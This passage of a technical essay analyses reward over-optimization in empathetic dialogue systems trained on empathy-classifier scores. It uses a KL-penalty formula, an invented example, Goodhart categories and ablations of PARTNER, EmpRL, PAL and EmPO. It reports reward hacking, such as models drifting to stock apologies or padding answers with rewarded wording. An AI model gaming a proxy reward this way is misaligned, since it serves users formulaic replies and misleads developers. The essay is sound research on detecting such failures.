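The first term doesn't depend on $p$. The remaining sum is another KL divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when $p=p^*$. So the best policy is the starting model with each reply's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the score as the evidence. On that reading, a classifier that overrates a phrase gives false evidence in its favour.

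For any two replies $a$ and $b$, the formula gives

$$\frac{p^*(a\mid x)}{p^*(b\mid x)}=\frac{p_0(a\mid x)}{p_0(b\mid x)}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,a)-r(x,b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the classifier ignores context, the last factor is the same for every message. Training then multiplies the odds of the stock phrase by the same number whether the seeker wrote about a surgery or a burglary, and the message affects the reply only through the starting model's probabilities.

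### An invented example

Suppose a starting model writes three kinds of reply. Stock replies make up 20 per cent, score 2.0 on the classifier and are worth 2 to human readers. Specific replies also make up 20 per cent, score 1.4 and are worth 4. The other 60 per cent score 0 and are worth 1. The table applies the formula to these invented numbers as the penalty gets weaker. The last column is the correlation between score and human value across the replies the model writes at each stage.

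| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Stock | Specific | Other | Mean score | Mean human value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.68 | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 51% | 28% | 21% | 1.42 | 2.35 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 74% | 22% | 4% | 1.79 | 2.40 | −0.26 |
| 0.2 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 1.97 | 2.09 | −0.98 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while human value rises and then falls. As the penalty weakens, a reply's share grows while its score is above the model's current average. Specific replies score 1.4, so their share grows until the average reaches 1.4, at a $\beta$ of about 1.03, and then shrinks. Human value keeps rising a little longer because stock replies are replacing "other" replies, which readers like even less than stock ones. It peaks at 2.43 when $\beta$ is about 0.63. By then few "other" replies remain, so stock replies mostly replace specific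 ones, and each replacement lowers human value by two points.

The correlation column shows why ordinary validation would miss this. Under the formula, the rate at which human value changes as $1/\beta$ grows equals the covariance between score and value among the model's current replies. A developer who compared the classifier with human ratings on the starting model's replies would find a correlation of 0.70 and could reasonably go ahead with training. The relationship reverses only after training has changed the model's replies.

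The outcome depends on the invented values. With no penalty, human value would settle at 2.0, still better than the starting model. If readers valued stock replies at 1.5, human value would fall from 1.70 to 1.50, so training would make the system worse. If the classifier instead scored specific replies 2.0 and stock replies 1.4, the two shares would swap and human value would rise to 3.90 at a $\beta$ of 0.2.

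Real specific replies would not all score the same. Suppose half of them scored 2.0 and half 0.8, for the same average of 1.4. At a $\beta$ of 0.2, specific replies would then keep a third of the total instead of 5 per cent, and human value would level off at about 2.67. This is plausible because EPITOME's levels stop at 2, so a reply that says "I'm so sorry" and then discusses the surgery can tie with one that stops after the apology. With such ties the formula predicts a stall, since adding or dropping the specific part doesn't change the score.

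### Why a single phrase gets ahead

The formula describes where training would end up if it ran perfectly. Actual training works from samples: the model writes several replies to a message, the classifier scores them, and the algorithm makes the better ones more likely. In one common version, which Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the adjustment for reply $i$ in a group of $K$ depends on its advantage over the others:

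$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

This process helps a stock phrase in several ways.

Training can reinforce only what the model writes, and the starting model is already likely to write the stock phrase. If a phrase appears in a fifth of the starting model's replies, a group of eight samples has an 83 per cent chance of containing it. For a wording that appears in one reply in a thousand, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

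The stock phrase is also short and fits in front of any reply. If a model opens a fifth of its replies with "I'm so sorry to hear that", opening all of them that way gives a KL divergence of $\log 5$, or about 1.6, from the original model, however long the rest of the reply is, provided the rest stays the same. If it instead always used a particular sentence that it originally wrote once in a thousand replies, the divergence would be about 6.9.

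The stock apology earns much the same score each time. The specific reply about the surgery could total 4 or 2 depending on how the classifier treats a question about the children, so a handful of samples gives a noisy estimate of its worth. The apology's advantage here comes from the sampling process. In the formula, variation helps the specific replies, as the example with split scores showed.

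Finally, conversations on different subjects all reinforce the apology, because one network answers them all. An update that makes the apology more likely after a message about surgery also makes it more likely after a message about a layoff, while an update that favours "Another delay, and now you have to explain it to the children" helps only with similar messages.

Once every reply in a group contains the phrase and earns the same score, every advantage is zero, so training does not move the model away from the phrase. Huang and colleagues observed something similar in general dialogue and summarization, where late in training the replies in a group became more alike and the reward model gave them nearly identical scores. Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards varied word choice. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this is not enough once a policy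 is confident in a poor solution.

Rewarding each reply separately also leaves repetition unpenalized, because the total reward is a sum over replies and no term compares one reply with another. A system that sends the same sentence to a thousand seekers, or to one seeker five times, scores as well as one that writes a different, equally high-scoring sentence each time. The KL penalty discourages repetition only indirectly, by pulling the phrase back toward its frequency in the starting model.

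### Over-optimization in other learned rewards

The pattern in the invented example is called reward over-optimization, and it has also been studied outside empathy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it using a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human ratings was too expensive. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons between pairs of replies, and the researchers trained much smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's replies.

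The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The first curve is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ replies without changing the model, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and the second at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, so a smaller $b$ lets optimization go further before the gold score falls. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, but larger language models reached their best gold score at about the same distance as smaller ones.

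Later work has repeatedly found the same curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as consistent across training methods and model sizes. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a model can safely move given the amount of data behind the proxy. In their theory, the achievable gain grows like $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. The result held when they reweighted sampled replies by the exponential formula above instead of using best-of-$n$.

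On this account, more labels help slowly. Going from ten thousand labels to a hundred million doubles $\log M$ but raises the best achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. A context-blind classifier may improve even less, because in the theory, the proxy's errors come from too little data. More labels from the same support forums would still include few cases where "I'm sorry" is the wrong reply, so the error would remain.

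In two recent cases, training led models to use wording that the reward favoured. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that names the emotions in a recording earned its reward by matching words in a reference answer. The metric gave no credit for synonyms, and extra guesses raised the chance of a match, so the model produced long lists of emotion words until the researchers added a length penalty. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal-reasoning model on a proxy reward added an average of 86 words per answer and a lot of legal-sounding language, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. Neither system was offering sympathy, so these cases support only the claim that training can lead a model to rewarded wording.

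### Which variety of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. In the regressional variety, selecting for high values of a noisy measure also selects for noise. In the extremal variety, optimization moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. In the causal variety, intervening on the system breaks the link that made the measure informative. In the adversarial variety, another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

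The stock phrase is mainly a causal case of Goodhart's law. Among forum volunteers, "I'm so sorry" was a sign of attention. Training directly makes the phrase more frequent without increasing attention. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, giving the example of a teacher who changes grades without teaching the students anything.

The extremal form of Goodhart's law also applies. EPITOME's annotators rated replies by volunteers, who presumably didn't all open with the same sentence, so a heavily trained system's replies differ from anything in the classifier's training data. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to be the main cause of the fall in their experiments.

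Regressional effects can't explain a fall by themselves. If the proxy $\hat X$ is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score raises the expected true value by a fixed fraction of a point:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This fraction is always positive, so the expected true value still rises with the proxy score, but by less than the score does. In the invented example, the error always favours the same kind of reply, so it isn't independent noise. The adversarial label would require treating the dialogue system as an agent with its own goals, which the argument doesn't need because the formula contains only probabilities and scores.

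### Would a penalty or a better starting model prevent it?

A critic could accept all of this and still expect little harm in practice, because developers limit training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the best policy gives some probability to every output the starting model could produce, so it can't collapse onto a few. In the invented example, any $\beta$ above 0.63 stops training before human value peaks, so every step taken increases human value.

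The starting model matters just as much. Suppose it already wrote specific replies 60 per cent of the time and stock replies 2 per cent, with the same scores and values as before. At a $\beta$ of 0.5, specific replies would rise to 87 per cent and human value would rise from 2.82 to 3.71. Current language models may well be closer to this case than to the first one.

The best evidence for the KL penalty in dialogue comes from Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies, rewarding the bots for asking questions and for signs of a user's enjoyment, such as positive sentiment and laughter. Without the penalty, the bot asked a question every turn and made every reply the maximum length, with sentences such as "where did you say to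 me?". With it, the bot wrote realistic language and people rated it significantly higher overall.

But the penalized bots also drifted toward polite, cheerful and supportive phrases. They drew more of the rewarded reactions from users than the starting model did, but their quality ratings were no better. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the rewards didn't fully cover what makes a good conversation. So the penalty prevented nonsense but didn't fully solve the problem. Their reward was not an empathy classifier, and the bots were far weaker than current ones.

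The proof about collapse is also weaker than it seems. At a $\beta$ of 0.2 in the first example, every kind of reply is still possible, but 95 per cent of replies are stock. A penalty limits the shift towards stock replies but doesn't reverse it, because optimizing multiplies the odds of a stock reply over a specific one by $\exp(0.6/\beta)$, which is greater than 1 at any penalty strength. Even the better starting model shifts to stock replies as $\beta$ falls. Its human value has fallen back to 3.20 at a $\beta$ of 0.2, and stock replies make up 93 per cent of its output at 0.1.

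Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty protects the true value. If the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can earn an enormous reward while staying close to the starting model and being no more useful. This can't happen with a bounded reward, and EPITOME's levels stop at 2. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the outcome keeps improving as the penalty weakens. The classifier doesn't meet those conditions, because its error depends on the kind of reply. The theorems therefore rule out the worst case but don't guarantee a good outcome.

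A small KL budget, which limits how far training can move a model from its starting point, may even favour simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and found that small models and models with small KL budgets relied more on features such as length. A stock apology is also a simple feature, though that study didn't test one. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Training software often logs KL divergence per word fragment, so the divergence per reply may have been much larger.

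Much therefore depends on how a developer sets $\beta$. Gao and colleagues found that, in their experiments, a KL penalty acted like stopping training early, in that the gold score depended on how far the model had moved, whatever the penalty. A developer who chooses the stopping point by the classifier's score will always prefer to train further, because that score is still rising. To find the point at which replies are most valuable to people, the developer needs human ratings of replies from several stages of training.

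## What generators trained on empathy scores produce

If the argument about optimization is right, training on an empathy score should make stock phrases more common. Several published systems used an empathy classifier in training, which allows a partial check. The most informative evidence comes from ablations, in which researchers train the same system with and without one component and compare the results. Printed sample replies are weaker evidence because authors choose them and rarely show what the system wrote before training. For other effects, the only support is the optimization formula.

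PARTNER and EmpRL, Ma and colleagues' system built around level matching, used a classifier's score as a reward. Three other systems used such a score differently. *Exemplars-guided Empathetic Response Generation Controlled by the Elements of Human Communication* (Majumder, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEMPEx, which imitates human replies with the help of classifier-based losses. *PAL to Lend a Helping Hand* (Mishra, Priya and Ekbal, 2023) trained a counselling agent, PAL, to be polite and empathetic. *EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) trained a language model on pairs of better and worse replies.

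| System | Generator | Role of the empathy score | Other terms in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | DialoGPT, a GPT-2 model for conversation | Reward for raising the EPITOME total | Fluency, coherence, mutual information |
| EmpRL | T5-base, 220 million parameters | Reward for matching a human reply's EPITOME levels | KL penalty |
| LEMPEx | T5 design, trained from scratch | Loss for missing a human reply's EPITOME levels | Imitation of the human reply, sentiment |
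| PAL | GPT-2-medium | Reward for suitable empathy, on its own three-level scale | Politeness, consistency, diversity |
| EmPO | Zephyr-7B | Choosing among training settings | Preference for the real human reply over a mismatched one |

### A reward for raising the level

At each step, PARTNER picks a place in the volunteer's reply to insert or replace a sentence and writes that sentence, or it stops. Sharma and colleagues set the reward for an edit to

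$$r = 1.0\,r_e + 10\,r_f + 0.1\,r_c + 0.1\,r_m$$

Here $r_e$ is the classifier's total score for the rewritten reply minus its score for the original, so each extra EPITOME level adds a full point. The fluency term $r_f$ is higher for wording that GPT-2 rates as probable. The coherence term $r_c$ is the estimated probability that the new sentence belongs in the same reply as its neighbours. The term meant to keep replies specific and varied is $r_m$, which is based on the mutual information between the seeker's message $S$ and the rewritten reply $\hat R$:

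$$r_m = 0.5\log p(\hat R\mid S) + 0.5\log p(S\mid \hat R)$$

The second half comes from a language model that predicts the message from the reply. A specific reply makes the message much easier to predict than a stock phrase does, so this half favours specific replies. The first half favours stock phrases, which are among the most probable replies to any sad message. Stock phrases should also do well on fluency and coherence, so only half of one term clearly counts against them. The weight of 0.1 doesn't show how strong that effect is, because it also depends on the scale of the log-probabilities. Only the ablations can show whether it made a difference.

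### A reward for matching the level

EmpRL removes the incentive to pile up empathy. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned T5 on EmpatheticDialogues. They also trained three classifiers, one per mechanism, on EPITOME's Reddit exchanges. During reinforcement learning, each classifier rates both the model's reply and the human reference reply. The reward is

$$\mathcal{R}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \mathrm{CE}(\hat l_i,\,l_i)\Big)$$

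where $l_i$ is the reference's level on mechanism $i$, $\hat l_i$ is the classifier's prediction for the model's reply, and CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from the right answer. If $l_i$ is a single level and $\hat l_i$ is a set of probabilities, the cross-entropy equals $-\log \hat p_i(l_i)$, where $\hat p_i(l_i)$ is the probability that the model's reply has the reference's level. The exponential cancels the logarithms and leaves

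$$\mathcal{R}=\prod_i \hat p_i(l_i)$$

The reward ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when all three classifiers are confident that the model's reply has the same empathy levels as the human listener's reply. If the listener offered no sympathy, an apology lowers the reward, so the model can't raise its reward by putting an apology, an interpretation and a question into every reply.

The reward doesn't depend on how a reply reaches its empathy level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference expresses strong sympathy and nothing else. The starting model gives a stock apology 20 per cent of the time, a specific condolence 5 per cent of the time, and a reply at the wrong level otherwise. Both kinds of condolence get a reward of 0.8, and the rest get 0.1. With the KL penalty weight of 0.2 that Ma and colleagues used, the best policy gives the stock apology 73 per cent of the time and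 the specific condolence 18 per cent. The stock apology is nearly four times as common as before. It is still four times as common as the specific condolence, because equal rewards don't change the ratio between them.

Level matching could even favour the stock apology, because the reward is a probability and not a level. A classifier is likely to be most confident about wording that was common in its training data. If the stock apology received a reward of 0.9 and the specific condolence 0.6, training would raise the odds of the apology over the condolence from four to one to about eighteen to one. This is only a prediction. Ma and colleagues trained for 1,600 steps, by which time the reward had levelled off, and they don't report how confident their classifiers were about particular phrases.

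LEMPEx uses a gentler form of level matching. Majumder and colleagues used classifiers trained on EPITOME data to assign levels to the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues. During training, small classifiers attached to the model's internal representation of its reply try to predict those levels, and their errors add to the training loss. Another loss covers sentiment, which EPITOME's levels omit. "That's wonderful" and "I'm so sorry" can both be strong emotional reactions, so the levels alone might not distinguish them. The main loss still trains the model to reproduce the human reply. The procedure doesn't reinforce whichever sampled reply scores best, so a phrase that the classifiers overrate has less opportunity to spread.

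Level matching depends on the quality of the reference replies. Sotolar and colleagues asked evaluators with an education in psychology or social work to rate replies on emotional understanding, appropriateness to the situation, naturalness and engagement. The evaluators rated replies from EmpatheticDialogues lower than those generated by the researchers' models. A system could therefore match the levels in this dataset perfectly and still be copying the empathy of replies that readers find weak.

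### Results with and without the reward

Ablations in PARTNER and EmpRL report a classifier measure alongside a common measure of variety, the number of distinct word pairs divided by the total number of words. PARTNER's classifier measure is the gain in EPITOME score over the volunteer's original reply, and EmpRL's is the agreement with the reference's levels, out of 100.

| Version | Classifier measure | Distinct word pairs (%) |
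|---|---|---|
| PARTNER, before reinforcement learning | +0.75 | 42.4 |
| PARTNER, all rewards | +1.64 | 38.1 |
| PARTNER, without mutual information | +1.61 | 38.6 |
| PARTNER, without coherence | +1.61 | 38.4 |
| EmpRL, before reinforcement learning | 65.7 | 25.2 |
| EmpRL, without the empathy reward | 65.9 | 25.1 |
| EmpRL, all rewards | 69.4 | 29.0 |
| EmpRL, without the KL penalty | 68.9 | 29.9 |

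Reinforcement learning more than doubled PARTNER's gain in empathy score, while the share of distinct word pairs fell by a tenth and the share of distinct single words by about a fifth. Both declines are in the predicted direction, but these shares also fall when a system writes more, because longer text repeats more words. PARTNER wrote about 70 per cent more sentences than the rival systems in the same paper, and Sharma and colleagues give no length for the version before reinforcement learning.

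That earlier version had already learned from the classifier's labels. Its designers took real replies, deleted the sentences that the classifier rated highly empathic, and trained the model to put them back. The comparison therefore shows the effect of optimizing the score further, not of using a classifier at all.

The mutual-information term had very little effect. Without it, the text became slightly more varied, and its similarity to the seeker's message, the paper's measure of specificity, fell from 0.9052 to 0.9045. Graduate students in clinical psychology preferred the full version for empathy about 55 per cent of the time over the versions without coherence or mutual information. Sharma and colleagues report this as statistically significant, but the margin is narrow for comparisons of 50 to 100 examples each. PARTNER's variety may come more from the task, since the rewritten reply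 often keeps the volunteer's own sentences.

The clearest collapse into repetition in the PARTNER paper came from a comparison system, a deep latent sequence model designed to change a text's style without paired examples. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned it on the exchanges that the EPITOME classifier had labelled. Only 0.02 per cent of its word pairs were distinct, against 38 per cent for PARTNER, and in two of the three printed examples its whole output is "I'm sorry to hear that." It still raised the empathy score by 0.97 on average, about twice as much as DialoGPT (0.47), whose replies were far more varied. The students preferred PARTNER for specificity about 90 per cent of the time.

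This is direct evidence that the score rises when a system repeats an apology, but weaker evidence that the classifier's labels caused the repetition. The paper has no version of the model trained on the same posts without those labels. The model's replies also had little in common with the ones it was supposed to rewrite, which suggests it was poorly suited to the task. MIME, a dialogue system trained without an empathy classifier, was nearly as repetitive and raised the score by 1.21.

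In EmpRL's ablation, by contrast, the empathy reward raised the share of distinct word pairs from 25.1 to 29.0 per cent. In the same comparison between the fine-tuned T5 and EmpRL on a second dataset, of Reddit conversations, the share rose from 25.5 to 28.4 per cent. Level matching might increase variety because the reference levels differ between conversations, so a model that always sympathizes in the same way loses reward. Ma and colleagues don't test this explanation.

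The rise in variety doesn't rule out more stock phrases. The measure pools all the words in the replies, so a model could open a third of them with "I know what you mean" and still vary the rest. Some of the added variety may also be awkward wording. Perplexity, which is lower for more natural text, rose from 12.1 to 12.9 with the empathy reward, and to 14.5 without the KL penalty. Ma and colleagues had to stop training the version without the penalty after 600 steps because its fluency kept getting worse.

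Agreement with the reference levels improved by about 3.5 points, as measured by the same classifiers that supplied the reward. People rated EmpRL's empathy at 3.73 out of 5, against 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 4.19 for ChatGPT. They didn't rate the fine-tuned T5 before reinforcement learning, so the human ratings don't isolate the effect of the empathy reward.

PAL combines eight rewards. Its creators weighted politeness and empathy equally and, for each, rewarded agreement with the human counsellor's replies in three ways. One of the empathy classifiers reads only the agent's reply, so it is context-blind by design. As printed, the formula for that reward falls as the classifier's probability for the generated reply rises, which is the reverse of the stated aim, so its exact effect on training is uncertain. The remaining two rewards are for consistency with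 the conversation and for diversity. The diversity reward at turn $T$ is

$$R_8=\mathrm{len}(d)-\frac{|w_{T-1}\cap w_T|}{|w_{T-1}\cup w_T|}$$

where $\mathrm{len}(d)$ is the length of the dialogue and $w_T$ is the set of words in the agent's reply. The fraction measures the overlap between two successive replies. An apology at the start of two long replies adds little overlap, and an apology in every second reply may add none. The reward also doesn't compare one client's conversation with another's.

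Mishra and colleagues tested one version of PAL without the consistency and diversity rewards and another without the six politeness and empathy rewards. Both did worse than the full system on their classifiers' measures. On the crime-victim dialogues, for example, correct empathy fell from 75.2 per cent to 73.3 per cent in the first version and 71.8 per cent in the second. But the automatic tests didn't measure repetition, so they can't show whether PAL needed its diversity reward to avoid stock phrases.

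Human evaluators rated repetition from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning less repetition. On the crime-victim dialogues, they gave PAL 3.68, compared with 3.10 for the model before reinforcement learning and 3.19 for a version trained with every reward set to zero. This is evidence against a collapse into repetition in the full system. The ratings don't show whether the empathy rewards made repetition better or worse, because the evaluators didn't rate the versions trained with only some of the rewards.

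### A preference for the fitting reply

EmPO, by contrast, did not use the empathy score as its training objective. Sotolar and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one reply in a pair more likely than the other. The preferred reply was the human listener's actual reply. The rejected reply came from a random conversation labelled with the opposite emotion, so a reply to someone in grief might be paired with one written for someone overjoyed. Sotolar and colleagues measured how far the EPITOME levels of the model's replies were from the reference's, and used that distance to choose training settings and evaluate the result.

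The table compares the model after supervised fine-tuning on EmpatheticDialogues with the same model after DPO. All 2,540 test conversations come from that dataset.

| Measure | Fine-tuned | After DPO | Human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from reference, emotional reactions | 0.945 | 0.588 | 0 |
| Distance from reference, interpretations | 0.726 | 0.796 | 0 |
| Distance from reference, explorations | 0.647 | 0.720 | 0 |
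| Different first words | 48 | 256 | 370 |
| Specificity, based on how rare the words are | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The fine-tuned model opened 2,540 replies with only 48 different words, a strong sign of formulaic openings. DPO brought both the openings and the specificity much closer to those of human replies. This may be because the rejected replies were fluent and often warm but answered someone else, so wording that fits any conversation did little to distinguish the preferred reply from the rejected one. Sotolar and colleagues don't test that explanation, and they had to redraw the rejected replies every round to keep training stable.

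The average distance from the reference levels also improved, from 0.773 to 0.701, but entirely because of emotional reactions. Interpretations and explorations, which are closer to understanding, moved further from the human replies. Sotolar and colleagues warn that generic replies may score well individually, so they measured diversity separately.

### Sympathy and questions in the printed replies

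Mishra and colleagues print full conversations with PAL and with the model before reinforcement learning, which comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In one pair, a client reports that someone is harassing her through her late ex-boyfriend's account. The earlier model asks blunt questions, such as "Why are you feeling depressed?", and never expresses sympathy in six turns. PAL expresses sorrow or understanding in four of its eleven turns, including "I am really saddened to learn this" and "I understand it's a difficult time for you".

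Both are stock phrases. Another apology sounds more specific but gets the duration wrong. After the client says the problem began about two weeks ago, PAL replies, "I'm sorry for your week-long struggle". Still, the sympathy may have helped. The client talking to the earlier model gave up, saying it didn't seem to want to help, while PAL's client stayed and accepted a referral. The evaluator gave PAL's conversation 4 out of 5 for correct empathy and the other one 2. The clients didn't write the same messages in both conversations and the researchers chose the examples, so the pair can't show how often PAL sympathizes or whether the empathy rewards were responsible.

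PAL also asks generic questions. Mishra and colleagues note that it sometimes asks too many questions, which may annoy users, and recommend training it to ask only relevant ones. In a conversation about smoking, PAL asks the client to rate his readiness to quit from one to ten. He answers that he has no intention of quitting, and PAL asks him for the number again. They attribute this to a lack of common-sense knowledge. They also found that PAL could become repetitive after several short answers such as "Yes" or "I don't know", which they attribute to training dialogues that mostly contain long messages. They don't report whether the earlier model had the same problems.

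Some of EmpRL's printed replies are generic and others are specific. For a speaker complaining about a neighbour who blocked the way with her aggressive dog, EmpRL generated "I see. I know what you mean. We all have trouble with our neighbors." The first two sentences would fit any complaint. For another speaker, who mentioned that the toy chain Toys-R-Us had closed, it generated a question about whether there was another place to take the kids, which would fit few other messages. PARTNER's edits vary in the same way. It added "That's awful" and "What caused you to break?" to a volunteer's question about two friends, and "It's hard to find others who can relate" to a reply to someone who felt that nobody cared about their existence.

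LEMPEx can pick up stock phrases independently of the empathy score, because it retrieves human replies to similar messages and uses them as examples. Majumder and colleagues cite "I am sorry to hear that" as the kind of useful phrase these examples supply. For a speaker whose father had called in tears asking for help, the retrieved examples included "Why what happened?" and "How come?", but LEMPEx wrote a better reply: "Oh that sounds scary! Did he say what was going on? Is he alright?"

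### The missing before-and-after experiment

PARTNER, EmpRL and PAL each have a version from before reinforcement learning, but none of the papers compares how often stock phrases or generic questions appear before and after. Ma and colleagues read the replies from ChatGPT and EmpRL to 100 conversations and counted how many followed a template that restates the emotion and then adds information. They didn't do this for T5 before reinforcement learning, so the count can't show whether the reward made templates more common. For these systems, the claim that a classifier reward makes stock phrases more frequent is therefore still a prediction. A few samples and PARTNER's fall in variety support it, while EmpRL's rise in variety is evidence against it.

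A direct test would use three copies of the same starting model. One would receive a reward for the highest empathy score, another would receive the level-matching reward, and a control would go through the same reinforcement learning with every reward term except the empathy score. Researchers would save each copy at several points in training and have each saved version answer the same unseen messages.

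They would then count stock phrases and generic questions from a list fixed before training. The nine sentences that Lee and colleagues extracted from the EPITOME data would be a good start, with a similarity measure to catch close variants such as "so sorry you're going through this". The count should be per reply and per word, because longer replies have more room for an apology. As a second measure, human readers could see a reply and two seekers' messages and guess which message it answers. If training replaces understanding with formula, readers should guess correctly less often as the empathy score rises.

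The control is essential for identifying why stock phrases become more common. The classifier would be responsible if the increase appeared only in the copies with an empathy reward, whereas an increase in every copy would come from reinforcement learning or the other rewards. The level-matching copy would test the prediction that matching makes stock phrases more common, along with everything else at the right level. Human ratings of the same replies would show whether the change matters to readers, who may welcome some extra apologies.

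Much of this would need few resources, because EmpRL's code and data are public, its generator is small, and its ablation already includes a version trained without the empathy reward. With the 2,540 test conversations in EmpatheticDialogues, a rise in stock phrases from 20 to 25 per cent of replies would be more than four times the sampling error. Differences between training runs would be a larger source of uncertainty, so researchers would need to repeat each run from several random starting points. Ma and colleagues used five for their main results.

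## Formulaic replies from systems with no empathy classifier in training

A system trained on an empathy score may write stock phrases because its starting model already did. Dialogue models learn from human text, which contains plenty of "I'm so sorry to hear that". Most learn through likelihood training, which makes the human reply as probable as possible. Developers of large language models usually add preference training, which makes a model more likely to write the kind of reply that people chose over an alternative. If these steps already produce formulaic sympathy, a stock phrase from a classifier-trained system is weak evidence that the classifier caused it.

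### Distinct replies from nine systems

Of the 21 systems that Lee and colleagues surveyed in 2024, nine had public code and used EmpatheticDialogues as training data. The researchers gave each of the nine the same 5,255 prompts from the dataset's test conversations. For later turns, the prompt contained the human listener's earlier replies, so no system could copy its own previous replies.

They then looked for repeated wording with a procedure they call folding. For every sequence of two or more words, it multiplies the number of words by the number of times the sequence occurs. It replaces the sequence that has the highest product with a placeholder, treats the placeholder as a new word and repeats until no sequence occurs more than once. In their example, three replies open with "I am so sorry", which scores 4 × 3 = 12 and becomes a placeholder. Two of those replies continue with "to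 hear", so the placeholder and these two words score 3 × 2 = 6 and become a second placeholder.

Lee and colleagues call the folded replies templates, meaning templates of wording, not of moves. Folding is reversible, so each distinctly worded reply has its own template. "I'm so sorry to hear that" and "I'm so sorry to hear this" therefore count as two templates.

Lee and colleagues also measured shared phrases by arranging the folded replies in a tree, where replies with the same opening share a branch. The third column below gives the percentage of points in that tree that are placeholders, so a higher figure means more repeated phrases.

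| Writer | Distinct replies, of 5,255 | Placeholders in the tree (%) | Different first words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 5,201 | 13.1 | 407 |
| EmoCause | 4,795 | 22.7 | 759 |
| MIME | 4,719 | 26.7 | 17 |
| EmpHi | 3,386 | 35.3 | 25 |
| Original EmpatheticDialogues system | 2,614 | 39.4 | 37 |
| CARE | 1,921 | 46.9 | 21 |
| SEEK | 1,009 | 51.3 | 23 |
| MoEL | 984 | 53.7 | 20 |
| KEMP | 925 | 49.9 | 10 |
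| CEM | 795 | 52.1 | 23 |

CEM used each of its replies between six and seven times on average, while 99 per cent of the human listeners' replies in the same dataset were distinct. The stock phrases come from the training text, but their concentration in the systems' replies must come from how the systems learn or choose their words.

EmoCause and MIME are the exceptions, but MIME's variety is shallow. Its 4,719 distinct replies have only 17 different first words. Chen, Li and Yang (2022), in *EmpHi*, found that only 1.3 per cent of MIME's word pairs were distinct, compared with 4.5 per cent for MoEL and 43.2 per cent for human replies. They sampled five replies per conversation from MIME for at least one other measure, and if they did so here, the extra text would lower MIME's percentage. Even so, the two results suggest that MIME recombines a small stock of phrases into many slightly different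 replies.

MIME's design is a likely reason. Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) had noticed that MoEL often gave generic and repetitive replies, so they made MIME choose the mix of emotions in each reply partly at random. MIME can therefore word its replies to similar messages differently without using more of what the seeker wrote.

Lee and colleagues also measured how rare the words in each reply were. With $R$ as the number of samples in a dataset and $c_w$ as the number that contain the word $w$, the score for a word is

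$$\mathrm{IDF}(w)=\log\frac{R}{c_w},\qquad \mathrm{NIDF}(w)=\frac{\mathrm{IDF}(w)-\min \mathrm{IDF}}{\max \mathrm{IDF}-\min \mathrm{IDF}}$$

A reply's score is the average rarity of its words, from 0 for the most common vocabulary to 1 for the rarest. All nine systems, including MIME and EmoCause, scored below the human listeners. Most were within 0.005 of the original EmpatheticDialogues system, and four scored below it. Lee and colleagues call this measure specificity, but it doesn't compare the reply with the seeker's message, so a reply full of rare words about the wrong subject would score well.

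### Classifiers in the nine systems' training

Several of these systems contain a classifier, but usually not one that measures empathy. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018), which introduced EmpatheticDialogues, describes training systems to maximize the likelihood of the human listener's reply. MoEL and MIME also learn to classify the emotion in the speaker's message, such as sadness or joy, but this classifier does not score the reply.

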